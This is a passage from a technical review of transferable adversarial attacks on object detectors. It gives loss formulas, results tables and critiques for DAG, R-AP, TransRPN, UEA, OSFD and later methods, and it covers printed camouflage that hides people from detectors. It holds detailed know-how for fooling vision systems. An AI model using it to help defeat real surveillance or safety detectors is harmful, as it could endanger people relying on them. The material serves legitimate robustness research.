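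At each step, DAG computes a gradient using only the proposals that the detector still labels correctly. It scales the gradient so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5, then adds it to the image. It stops when no correctly labelled proposals remain, or after 150 steps. With a VGG16 backbone, it needed 41 steps on average.

These scores come from the second stage of the detector. DAG's loss contains no objectness score, and the RPN only supplies the list of proposals. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless describes DAG as fooling the RPN.

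Changing the image also changes that list of proposals. If DAG relabels only the 300 or so proposals that the RPN normally passes on, the RPN may propose slightly different boxes on the perturbed image, and the second stage may label those correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the overlap limit in the RPN's non-maximum suppression from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. In the earlier dog example, a limit of 0.90 keeps all four boxes, while a limit of 0.70 deletes B and D because they overlap A by 0.82 and 0.74.

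DAG uses only the proposals in this larger set that overlap a real object by more than 0.1 and give that object's class a score above 0.1. Any new box that the RPN puts on an object is then likely to be within a few pixels of one that the attack has already targeted. The attack got stronger as the overlap limit for the RPN's non-maximum suppression rose.

### What DAG's transfer results suggest about backbones

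On PASCAL VOC, DAG cut the mAP of the detector it was computed on, a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone, from 69.14 to 5.92. With the rows and columns of the noise shuffled, the same detector scored 68.68, so the noise's pattern matters, not just its amount.

Transfer was much weaker. Noise from a Faster R-CNN with the older ZF backbone lowered the VGG16 version only to 66.01. It lowered a ResNet-101 version of R-FCN, another two-stage detector, from 78.06 to 75.87.

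Xie and colleagues also computed DAG perturbations on segmentation networks, which label pixels and have no RPN, proposals or boxes. The table shows how these perturbations affected the VGG16 Faster R-CNN on a separate set of 687 images.

| Noise computed on | Backbone | mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | | 68.88 |
| Segmentation network | AlexNet | 68.62 |
| Faster R-CNN | ZF | 66.63 |
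| Segmentation network | VGG16 | 56.33 |
| The same Faster R-CNN | VGG16 | 7.17 |

A segmentation network with the same backbone was a better surrogate than a detector of the same design with a different backbone. In the other direction, noise from the VGG16 detector lowered the VGG16 segmentation network's score on its own accuracy measure from 54.87 to 43.06, while noise from the ZF detector lowered it only to 51.94. This is fairly good evidence that DAG's noise transfers through backbone features, since the segmentation network has no proposals to attack. But a 12.6-point drop is small compared with the drop of almost 62 points on the surrogate itself.

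DAG's noise was also very faint, and stronger noise might have transferred better. Its average change across four detectors was between 0.0015 and 0.0027 of the full pixel range, or less than 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, while later attacks allow changes of about 15. When Xie and colleagues added up the noise from two detectors and two segmentation networks, R-FCN's score fell from 80.20 to 64.52, but they tested this on only 110 images.

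### R-AP: low scores and misshapen boxes

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the RPN itself. They reasoned that most detectors of the time relied on one of a few standard RPNs, as did most instance segmentation methods, which outline each object separately. If the RPN produces no good proposals, the stages after it have nothing to work with. Their attack, R-AP, minimises the sum of two losses:

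$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum_j z_j \log s_j$$

$$L_{\text{shape}} = \sum_j z_j\big[(\Delta x_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta y_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta w_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta h_j-\tau)^2\big]$$

Here $s_j$ is the objectness score of proposal $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the proposal overlaps a real object by more than 0.1 and has a score above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The four $\Delta$ values are the two shifts and two stretches that the RPN applies to the prior box. The label loss lowers the scores of proposals with $z_j = 1$. The shape loss pulls all four $\Delta$ values towards the constant $\tau$, which Li and colleagues set to 100,000.

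No box can get close to that value, so in practice the shape loss increases every adjustment, which moves the box to the lower right and enlarges it.

Li and colleagues do not discuss how the size of $\tau$ affects the balance between the shape and label losses. The derivative of $(\Delta x_j-\tau)^2$ with respect to $\Delta x_j$ is $2(\Delta x_j-\tau)$, or about −200,000. The derivative of $\log s_j$ with respect to the raw score behind $s_j$ is $1-s_j$, which is below 0.6 for any proposal that counts. R-AP adds the two gradients before rescaling the total, so the shape loss should dominate the total almost completely. If the code follows the printed formulas, R-AP mainly attacks box shapes, and the scores fall mostly as a by-product.

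Li and colleagues tested R-AP on 3,000 COCO images, using noise from five RPNs with different backbones. They limited the noise to a root-mean-square change of about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, noise from the VGG16 RPN reduced the mAP of its own Faster R-CNN from 59.2 to 5.1. The same noise reduced a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 from 59.5 to 47.9 and R-FCN from 60.1 to 54.5. Adding the noise from all five RPNs at half strength reduced R-FCN to 47.0 and Mask R-CNN, an instance segmentation method, from 60.3 to 43.6.

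These results give little support to the theory behind the attack. Every target had an RPN, so a weakness common to RPNs should have produced strong transfer, but noise from a single RPN usually lowered other detectors' scores by only 3 to 12 points. R-AP's best single surrogate against R-FCN had a ResNet-101 backbone, which R-FCN commonly has too. Li and colleagues did not test any one-stage detectors.

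### An RPN term in printed camouflage

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, used a similar loss to design patterns for clothing. Its RPN term is

$$L_{\text{rpn}} = \operatorname{mean}_i\big[\mathcal{L}(s_i, y) + s_i\lVert d_i-\Delta d_i\rVert_1\big].$$

The first part pushes each objectness score $s_i$ towards the background value $y$. The second pushes the box coordinates $d_i$ towards preset wrong values $\Delta d_i$. Multiplying by $s_i$ concentrates the distortion on confident boxes, and lowering a score then reduces both parts. For roughly the first 100 rounds, the attack targets only the RPN, which removes many good proposals. After that, it also targets the second stage's labels and boxes.

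In rendered scenes with a standing person, a VGG16 Faster R-CNN detected the person in 7% of images under the full attack and 18% under an attack on the classifier alone. With ResNet-101, the figures were 11% and 30%. Huang and colleagues correctly concluded that the full attack is stronger, but it adds both the RPN term and a loss on the second stage's boxes, so we can't tell how much the RPN term contributes.

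The patterns also worked on one-stage detectors. A pattern made on the VGG16 Faster R-CNN cut SSD's detection rate for a walking person from 75% to 13%, and YOLOv2's from 100% to 59%. A pattern made on the ResNet-101 version cut the rates to 16% and 38%. SSD had a VGG16 backbone, so matching the backbone hardly helped the attack on SSD.

### TransRPN: the same surrogate with a feature loss

Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, a team that includes three of R-AP's authors, concluded that losses on the RPN's final outputs overfit to the surrogate. They replaced them with a loss on intermediate feature maps:

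$$L_f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{f_i^{\top}f'_i}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert f'_i\rVert}$$

Here $f_i$ is a feature map of the clean image, flattened into a vector, and $f'_i$ is the same map for the perturbed image. Each term is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. TransRPN minimizes the average similarity over $k=3$ feature maps.

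For example, suppose a clean map is (3, 4, 0). Doubling it to (6, 8, 0) leaves the similarity at 1, so the attack gains nothing by strengthening all the features equally. Changing it to (0, 4, 3) lowers the similarity to 0.64, because one feature has replaced another. The loss therefore rewards changes to the set of active features, anywhere in the image, and requires no labels or boxes.

Li and colleagues start from the clean image, where similarity is highest, so in theory the gradient at the first step is zero. Presumably rounding errors give that step an arbitrary direction, much as a random starting point would, and the later steps then have a nonzero gradient to follow.

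TransRPN uses the momentum method described earlier, with a budget of 15, a step size of 1 and at most 20 steps. Li and colleagues computed noise on four RPNs and tested it on nine detectors with 1,000 COCO images. The table gives each detector's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last four columns are labeled with the backbone of the RPN used to compute the noise.

| Target | Clean | Random noise | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
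|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SSD, VGG16 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
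| SSD, MobileNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

This is a large improvement on R-AP. Noise from the VGG16 RPN cut every other Faster R-CNN to 0.04 or less and both YOLO versions to 0.05 or less. It also cut Mask R-CNN from 0.54 to 0.02 and YOLACT, an instance segmentation method without an RPN, from 0.49 to 0.07. All of these are older convolutional designs, and noise attacks have since transferred poorly to detection transformers.

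TransRPN was not clearly the best attack of its time against every detector. On PASCAL VOC images of 300 by 300 pixels, it cut SSD's score from 0.68 to 0.26, while DAG cut it only to 0.64. UEA, a rival attack that trains a separate network to generate the noise, cut it further, to 0.20.

### The ablation that separates the losses

The most useful experiment in the paper keeps the surrogate and changes only the loss. The confidence loss is R-AP's label loss, now counting every proposal that overlaps a real object by more than 0.5. The shape loss has changed more. It is now

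$$L_s = \exp\Big\{-\sum_j z_j\lVert \Delta_j-\bar{\Delta}_j\rVert^2\Big\},$$

where $\Delta_j$ stands for the four predicted adjustments and $\bar{\Delta}_j$ for the correct ones. It pushes the adjustments away from their correct values in any direction, instead of towards a huge constant. The ablation therefore doesn't test R-AP exactly as Li and colleagues had published it.

| Loss | VGG16 RPN: SSD-VGG16 | VGG16 RPN: SSD-ResNet50 | VGG16 RPN: YOLOv3 | ResNet-50 RPN: SSD-VGG16 | ResNet-50 RPN: SSD-ResNet50 | ResNet-50 RPN: YOLOv3 |
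|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Confidence + shape | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Feature | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Feature + shape | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Feature + confidence | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

On the VGG16 RPN, all three losses reduce the score of the surrogate's own detector from 0.47 to 0.02 or less. The feature loss transfers best to SSD-VGG16, reducing its score from 0.41 to 0.06, compared with 0.34 under the confidence loss and 0.29 under the shape loss.

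With the ResNet-50 RPN, the confidence loss leaves these three targets at 0.39, 0.41 and 0.38, the same as random noise does. An attack that lowers the scores of an RPN's proposals can therefore ruin that RPN's own detector and still be no better than random noise on SSD and YOLO. If detectors shared a weakness in how they score candidate boxes, this loss should have done more damage than random noise.

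Adding an output loss to the feature loss also made transfer worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the output loss diverting part of the gradient, which is plausible, but the scale of the losses probably matters too. The feature loss is an average that can't exceed 1, while the confidence loss is a sum over many proposals. The shape loss shrinks exponentially as the boxes move away from their correct positions. This may be why it did less harm than the confidence loss when combined with the feature loss, and why confidence plus shape gave almost the same results as confidence alone. With carefully chosen weights, a combined loss might transfer at least as well as the feature loss, so the ablation is stronger evidence about each loss alone than about combinations.

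Li and colleagues also tried randomly resizing and padding the image during the attack, which helps noise transfer between image classifiers. With the VGG16 surrogate, this made transfer worse, raising SSD-VGG16's score from 0.06 to 0.11. With ResNet surrogates, it made little difference to the attack on SSD and somewhat weakened the attack on other Faster R-CNN models.

### Is the RPN a common bottleneck?

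Li and colleagues argue that the RPN is a core part of Faster R-CNN and resembles SSD and YOLO, since all of them adjust and score boxes in a single pass. The resemblance is real, but the feature loss does not use it. For the VGG16 version, the three feature maps come from Conv3-3, Conv4-3 and Conv5-3, all in the backbone. The RPN's own small network comes after Conv5-3, which is VGG16's last convolutional layer.

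Deleting the layers that turn Conv5-3 into scores and boxes would not change the feature loss or its gradient, so TransRPN would produce the same noise. The RPN can affect the attack only indirectly, because training it to find objects also changed the backbone's weights. From the list of layers, it is reasonable to infer that TransRPN works by damaging features that detectors share, but Li and colleagues did not run their attack on a VGG16 that had never been part of an RPN.

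Dispersion Reduction is the closest thing to such a test. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) computed noise on ordinary image classifiers by minimising the standard deviation of one feature map. When a map's values are nearly equal, the later layers get little information about where anything is. For VGG16, the map came from Conv3-3, one of the three layers that TransRPN attacks.

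When Li and colleagues ran Dispersion Reduction on 224 by 224 pixel images, it lowered SSD-VGG16's score from 0.23 to 0.08 and YOLOv3's from 0.18 to 0.06. TransRPN lowered them to 0.04 and 0.03. A surrogate with no RPN therefore achieved most of TransRPN's reduction on these one-stage detectors.

On a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 the gap was much wider, with Dispersion Reduction at 0.17 and TransRPN at 0.02. This may be because the RPN's training helps against other detectors with an RPN, or because TransRPN attacks three layers instead of one and uses a different loss. The rerun may also understate Dispersion Reduction, since Lu and colleagues had cut a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 to 0.025 on COCO.

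The shared-features explanation has a serious problem, though, at least if it means that noise transfers best between detectors with the same backbone. Using VGG16 as the surrogate mattered more than matching the target's backbone. The ResNet-50 surrogate lowered SSD-ResNet50 only from 0.42 to 0.31, while the VGG16 surrogate lowered it to 0.16. The VGG16 surrogate was also better against every SSD and YOLO target with a MobileNet backbone.

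Li and colleagues suggest that residual networks such as ResNet-50, in which skip connections carry features past some layers, produce gradients that generalise less well. Other results don't fit this well. In Lu and colleagues' tests of Dispersion Reduction, a ResNet-152 classifier was about as good a surrogate as VGG16. Attacks made with ResNet-152 reduced SSD to 4.7% mAP and Faster R-CNN to 2.3%, compared with 3.9% and 2.5% for VGG16. In the camouflage tests, ResNet-101 was the better surrogate against most targets.

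A simpler possibility is that Li and colleagues chose less suitable layers for their ResNet surrogates. They used the feature maps after the first three residual blocks, whereas Lu and colleagues found that attacking the middle layers of VGG16 did more damage than attacking the early or late ones. If "block" means one of the small repeated units that make up a ResNet, all three maps lie near the start of the network. If it means one of the large groups of those units, this explanation is weaker.

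Another pattern in the TransRPN results seems at first to favour the bottleneck theory. Every surrogate cut every Faster R-CNN to 0.08 or less, even when the backbones differed, but the ResNet surrogates left SSD-VGG16 at about 0.2. Perhaps detectors with an RPN share something that SSD lacks.

Image size could also produce this pattern. Faster R-CNN works on large images, while SSD300 shrinks a typical COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels to 300 by 300, which averages away some of the fine noise. Li and colleagues found that shrinking images to 75% of their size made little difference, but SSD300 shrinks them further. In a separate test on small images, the VGG16 surrogate left SSD-ResNet50 with about a fifth of its clean accuracy, compared with almost two fifths at full size. That fits the image-size explanation but does not prove it, because the noise was also computed at a different size.

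The RPN is therefore probably not the bottleneck in the sense Li and colleagues intended. A direct test would compute the same feature loss on four sets of VGG16 weights, from a classifier, a segmentation network, SSD and an RPN. If the noise computed with the RPN's weights transferred best, that would show that training for proposals creates especially useful features.

### A test in which box losses transferred better

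Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report contrary results in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*. Their attack, PRFA, queries the target repeatedly and doesn't need a surrogate, but they also compared three transfer attacks computed on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. Dispersion Reduction attacked the backbone's features, while DI-FGSM and TI-FGSM attacked the detector's box loss.

DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. TI-FGSM averages the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the image, which blurs the gradient. Both are meant to stop the noise from fitting the surrogate too closely. The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

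| Attack | What it attacks | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Dispersion Reduction | Backbone features | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| DI-FGSM | Box loss | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| TI-FGSM | Box loss | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The feature attack transferred worst, or tied for worst, on every target. It lowered the scores of ATSS, a detector that adapts its rule for matching boxes to objects, and the anchor-free FCOS by only three points each, while TI-FGSM lowered them by 15 and 12. Liang and colleagues used only 100 images, so a difference of two or three points may be due to chance, but TI-FGSM's lead on ATSS and FCOS is probably too large for that.

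DI-FGSM and TI-FGSM attack the same loss but differ by nine points on ATSS, while Dispersion Reduction and DI-FGSM differ by three. In this test, how an attack smoothed or varied the gradient mattered more than whether it targeted features or boxes.

In the group's follow-up paper, Liang and colleagues compared several ways of raising the classification loss over all of a Faster R-CNN's predicted boxes. The results also support TI-FGSM, since a version of it with momentum transferred best to YOLOX and CentripetalNet. About 20 steps worked best, and with more the noise began to overfit to the surrogate. This fits the idea that an output loss needs some protection against overfitting, but the paper doesn't repeat the comparison with a feature loss.

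### What could reconcile the two findings

The choice of backbone can't be the whole explanation. PRFA's feature attack used ResNet-50, which was also a poor surrogate in TransRPN, so we should expect it to transfer less well than an attack on VGG16. But even with the ResNet-50 RPN, TransRPN's feature loss reduced YOLOv3 to 0.17, compared with 0.38 and 0.36 for its output losses. A weaker surrogate shrinks the feature loss's advantage but doesn't reverse it.

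The two papers also tested different feature losses. Dispersion Reduction evens out a feature map, whereas TransRPN drives three maps away from their clean values. In Li and colleagues' comparison, TransRPN did more damage than Dispersion Reduction to all nine detectors. The PRFA paper did not test TransRPN, so its result against Dispersion Reduction may not hold against TransRPN.

But this doesn't explain why Dispersion Reduction did so well in Lu and colleagues' experiments. They compared it with DIM and TI-DIM, which combine the same tricks with momentum, and it was the best attack in 25 of 30 tests on detectors. Across all 30, it reduced mAP to 12.8% on average, compared with 16.7% for TI-DIM. The other attacks used a classification loss because the surrogates were image classifiers. The attacks PRFA was compared with instead used a Faster R-CNN's box loss, which provides gradients from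 many places in the image and so may transfer better to other detectors.

Lu and colleagues had also looked for a good layer to attack before running their main tests. An attack on a less suitable layer of a ResNet-50 could look much weaker, and PRFA reports only that its comparison used intermediate features.

Smoothness, raised in the discussion of NumbOD as a possible aid to transfer, may also be part of the answer. Lu and colleagues computed their noise on 224 by 224 pixel images for VGG16 and ResNet-152. Many detectors enlarge such small images, which turns each pixel of noise into a larger, smoother patch. TI-FGSM also produces smoother noise, because it blurs the gradient. This is only a conjecture, and it can't account for TransRPN, which transferred well with noise computed at full size and without blurring.

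The output losses in TransRPN's ablation were also weaker baselines than those in the PRFA paper. They used only the RPN's scores and adjustments, ignored the second stage, and relied on momentum alone to limit overfitting. Li and colleagues tried random resizing with the feature loss and with combinations that included it, but never with the confidence or shape loss alone, and they did not try TI-FGSM's blurring. Their ablation shows convincingly that a plain attack on the RPN's outputs transfers badly, but not that a feature loss would beat a well-smoothed attack on the whole detector's box loss.

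## Damaging the features where the proposals lie: UEA and its successors

TransRPN's feature loss doesn't use object locations. An attacker with a limited perturbation budget might do better to concentrate on the features that belong to objects. Wei and colleagues had already built an attack on this idea in 2018, the Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA). It uses the region proposals of a Faster R-CNN to choose which features to damage, and it transferred to SSD far better than DAG did. Later attacks find the objects in other ways, and some transfer very well, but there is surprisingly little evidence that the location information is the reason.

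### Training a network to make the noise

DAG, R-AP and TransRPN compute new noise for each image over many gradient steps. UEA instead trains a neural network, called the generator, that turns a clean image into an altered one in a single pass. Wei and colleagues trained the generator on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007, with a VGG16 Faster R-CNN as the surrogate.

In each training step, the altered image goes to two other networks. The first, the discriminator, learns to tell altered images from clean ones, and the generator learns to fool it. (This pairing is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.) The second is the surrogate, which turns the altered image into feature maps, proposals and class scores. The attack losses use these outputs, and their gradient passes back through the surrogate and the image to update the generator. The full loss for the generator is

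$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.05\,L_2 + L_{\text{class}} + \sum_m \lambda_m \lVert A_m\circ(X_m-R_m)\rVert_2.$$

$L_{\text{GAN}}$ falls as the generator gets better at fooling the discriminator, and $L_2$ is the distance between the clean and altered images. $L_{\text{class}}$ is DAG's loss, computed on proposals with a score of at least 0.7.

The last term is the feature loss. $X_m$ is a feature map of the altered image, $R_m$ is a random map that stays fixed throughout training, and $\circ$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Minimising this term pulls the features of every object towards the same random pattern, which leaves the later layers with less information for recognising each object. Wei and colleagues used two layers of VGG16, Conv3-3 and Conv4-2, with $\lambda_m$ set to 0.0001 and 0.0002 respectively.

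$A_m$ holds the pixel weights, which UEA computes from the scores of 300 proposals and maps onto the grid of the feature layer. In the earlier example, these weights are 0.18 on the dog and 0.001 in the sky. The norm squares each weighted difference, so the pull on a feature grows with the square of its weight. At the same distance from $R_m$, a feature on the dog is pulled 180², or 32,400, times as strongly as a feature in the sky.

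The weights also favour large objects. If only six of the 300 proposals cover a distant bird, with an average score of 0.9, its weight is 0.018 and its features are pulled a hundredth as strongly as the dog's. The class loss probably makes up for some of this, because it counts every confident proposal separately.

Wei and colleagues argued that the weights also make the noise harder to see by limiting how many pixels change. But the weights apply to features, each of which depends on a wide patch of the image, and the class loss has no such weights. When Chow and colleagues later reran UEA, it changed about 96% of pixels.

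### Was it the shared backbone?

On PASCAL VOC, UEA cut mAP from 0.70 to 0.05 on the Faster R-CNN it was trained against and from 0.68 to 0.20 on SSD300. DAG did equally well on Faster R-CNN but barely affected SSD300. On frames from the video dataset ImageNet VID, UEA cut mAP from 0.43 to 0.03 on Faster R-CNN and from 0.50 to 0.06 on SSD300.

The paper's ablation removes the feature loss and keeps the class loss. The attack stays about as strong on Faster R-CNN but becomes much weaker on SSD300, so the feature loss accounts for most of the transfer. Wei and colleagues did not test the weights separately, which would have required another generator with every entry of $A_m$ set to the same value. TransRPN's unweighted loss left SSD at 0.26 in a similar test, which suggests that the weights add little.

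Wei and colleagues attributed the transfer to the shared backbone, since both detectors use VGG16. Their experiment cannot confirm this because it has no target with a different backbone, but the rerun by Chow and colleagues includes one. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC for noise computed on a VGG16 Faster R-CNN, with TOG for comparison.

| Target | Backbone | Clean | TOG | UEA | Accuracy lost to UEA |
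|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 | VGG16 | 76.11 | 75.80 | 47.08 | 38% |
| SSD512 | VGG16 | 79.83 | 78.09 | 47.66 | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 83.43 | 79.47 | 51.92 | 38% |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNet | 71.84 | 68.60 | 31.88 | 56% |

Sharing VGG16 with the surrogate made no visible difference. The two SSD models, which share it, lost about as much accuracy as YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone and less than YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone.

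This result is consistent with the idea that UEA damages features common to many backbones, but Chow and colleagues attribute UEA's better transfer to its heavier distortion of the image. UEA has no perturbation budget, and only the $L_2$ term and the discriminator keep its changes small. In the rerun, its largest change to a pixel value was 0.343 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 87 on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with 8 for TOG. Random noise of the same strength would also do some harm, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the damage comes from UEA's particular pattern.

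### What a generator gains and loses

Once UEA's generator was trained, Wei and colleagues measured an attack time of 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 seconds for DAG. In the rerun, attack and detection together took 0.17 seconds with UEA, 1.68 with TOG and 7.99 with DAG. Detection alone accounts for about 0.14 seconds of UEA's total.

These times exclude the generator's training, which *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (2022) names as a drawback of UEA. The attacker trains the generator only once, so it makes sense for thousands of video frames but much less for a single photograph.

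The generator also produces images of only one size, 300 by 300 pixels. When Faster R-CNN ran at that size, UEA cut its mAP from 65.33 to 3.86. At 600 by 600, the attacker has to enlarge the altered image, and mAP fell only from 67.37 to 18.07. Enlarging the image further, to 800 by 800, did not weaken the attack any more, and mAP was 17.34. R-AP can compute noise for any image size, but its noise was much more sensitive to resizing. Noise computed at 600 by 600 reduced mAP to 4.78 at that size but left it at 50 or more at every other size Chow and colleagues tested.

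### OSFD: suppressing the strongest features

Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (2024), do without proposals. Their attack, OSFD, relies on the fact that a detector's backbone responds strongly where there are objects and weakly elsewhere, so the feature maps already show where the objects are. It maximises

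$$L = \sum_i \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j \big(F_{ij}(T(\tilde{x})) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\big)^2,$$

where $F_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of the feature map from stage $i$ of the backbone, $N_i$ is the number of entries in that map, $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one. $T$ is a random transformation that rotates or resizes the altered image slightly and then blurs it. The constant $k$ is 3.

Suppose a small rotation changes a feature on the dog from 10 to 8, and a feature just beside the dog from 0 to 2 because part of the dog has moved there. Ignoring the averaging, the gradient on each feature is twice the difference inside the brackets. The gradient on the dog is 2(8 − 3 × 10) = −44, which pushes the feature down, and the gradient beside it is 2(2 − 0) = 4, which pushes the feature up. The attack therefore weakens the object and strengthens its surroundings. With $k = 1$, the gradients would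 be −4 and 4, so the dog would get no special emphasis.

Multiplying out the square shows what $k$ adds. Writing $a$ for the altered feature and $c$ for the clean one,

$$(a-kc)^2 = (a-c)^2 - 2(k-1)\,ac + (k^2-1)\,c^2.$$

The last part does not depend on the noise. The middle part, summed over the map, penalizes the dot product of the clean and altered features, which is also the numerator of TransRPN's cosine similarity. OSFD's emphasis on objects is therefore closer to TransRPN than to UEA's proposal weights.

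OSFD uses the objects' boxes, taken from the image's labels, only in $T$. It rotates the image by up to 7 degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the image, and enlarges it more when the object is larger. The scale factor for the height is 1 plus 0.8 times the object's share of the image height, capped at 1.1, so any object taller than an eighth of the image gets the same factor.

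Ding and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 PASCAL VOC images with a budget of 5/255 and 200 steps. The table below shows mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, with a ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. VFNet, YOLOF and YOLOX are newer one-stage detectors, and Swin is a transformer backbone. NRDM is an older feature attack that amounts to OSFD with $k = 1$. TOG, NRDM and the first OSFD column all use momentum and ordinary random resizing.

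| Target | Backbone | Clean | TOG | NRDM | OSFD, ordinary resizing | Full OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 0.662 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 0.591 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 0.584 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 0.623 | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 0.521 | 0.173 | 0.180 | 0.080 | 0.049 |
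| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 0.656 | 0.254 | 0.320 | 0.132 | 0.077 |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.352 | 0.176 | 0.144 |

These are strong results for such faint noise. DETR has no prior boxes and no RPN, yet its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the surrogate was VFNet, an anchor-free detector, the average across its own targets was 0.042, close to the 0.039 for Faster R-CNN, so the attack evidently does not depend on an RPN in the surrogate either.

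The backbone matters much more here than it did in the rerun of UEA. Every attack in the table did the most damage to the four targets with a ResNet, and Ding and colleagues concluded that detectors with similar backbones share similar weaknesses. Perhaps faint noise has to fit the target's features fairly closely to do harm, while noise as strong as UEA's does not. This is a guess, because the surrogate's backbone family also differs between the two tests.

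Ding and colleagues also say that TOG generally transfers worse than NRDM, and they take this as support for attacking features. That holds for two of their four surrogates. The two attacks tie with Swin Mask R-CNN, and with Faster R-CNN, TOG's output loss does better on all seven targets. The PRFA comparison also favored the output loss.

### Choosing features by their gradients

A feature can have a large value but little effect on the detector's output. Suppose one feature has a value of 10, but raising it slightly hardly changes the score for "dog", while another has a value of 2 and a large effect on the score. OSFD focuses more on the first, while an attack that ranks features by the gradient of the score would focus more on the second.

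GHFD, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues published in 2024 as *Gradient-guided hierarchical feature attack for object detector*, belongs to this second family. Yahn and colleagues list it with a Faster R-CNN surrogate, 50 steps and a budget of 0.063 (16/255). With these settings it reduced DETR to 12.7 mAP, compared with 28.5 for UEA. The gap is large, but UEA as published also has a generator and a class loss, so the comparison does not show that choosing features by gradient works better than choosing them by proposal.

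Ding and colleagues' experiments offer a somewhat cleaner test. They included two attacks designed for image classifiers, NAA and RPA, which use averaged gradients to estimate each feature's importance. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, NAA and RPA left the seven targets at 0.125 and 0.103 on average, compared with 0.147 for NRDM, which doesn't weight features by importance. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, they did worse than NRDM, at 0.316 and 0.294 against 0.272. OSFD with ordinary resizing beat both NAA and RPA on every surrogate.

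Ding and colleagues blame overfitting to the detector's structure, which makes sense. Using gradients to measure how much a feature matters requires backpropagating through the surrogate's detection head, and the target may have a very different head. Weights based on feature strength avoid that problem because they come from the backbone alone.

### AugTrans: boxes that steer the image transformations

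Pandey, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AugTrans*, published in *Computers, Materials & Continua*, use object locations without attacking features at all. Their loss is a weighted sum of the surrogate's own training losses, which the attack maximises:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}}^{0.8} + L_{\text{box}} + 2\,L_{\text{obj}}^{0.8} + L_{\text{rpn-box}}.$$

The first two terms are the class and box losses of the second stage, and the last two are the objectness and box losses of the RPN. Pandey and colleagues say that the exponent of 0.8 stops easily fooled objects from dominating the gradient. In the printed formula, however, the exponent applies to each loss as a whole, so it can change the balance between the four losses but not between objects.

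The locations affect only the random transformations. At each of 160 steps, the attack averages the gradient over ten transformed copies of the image. It rotates them around the centre of the image, a random point or the centre of an object, by up to 8 degrees at first and 12 degrees at the end. It also resizes them by a factor of

$$s = (1 + r\rho)(1+\zeta),$$

where $r$ is the average height or width of the three largest objects as a share of the image, $\rho$ is a random number between 0.2 and 0.5, and $\zeta$ is a random number between −0.1 and 0.1. If the objects fill half the image height, $1 + r\rho$ lies between 1.10 and 1.25. If they fill a tenth, it lies between 1.02 and 1.05, and the random factor $1+\zeta$, which ignores the objects, has the larger effect.

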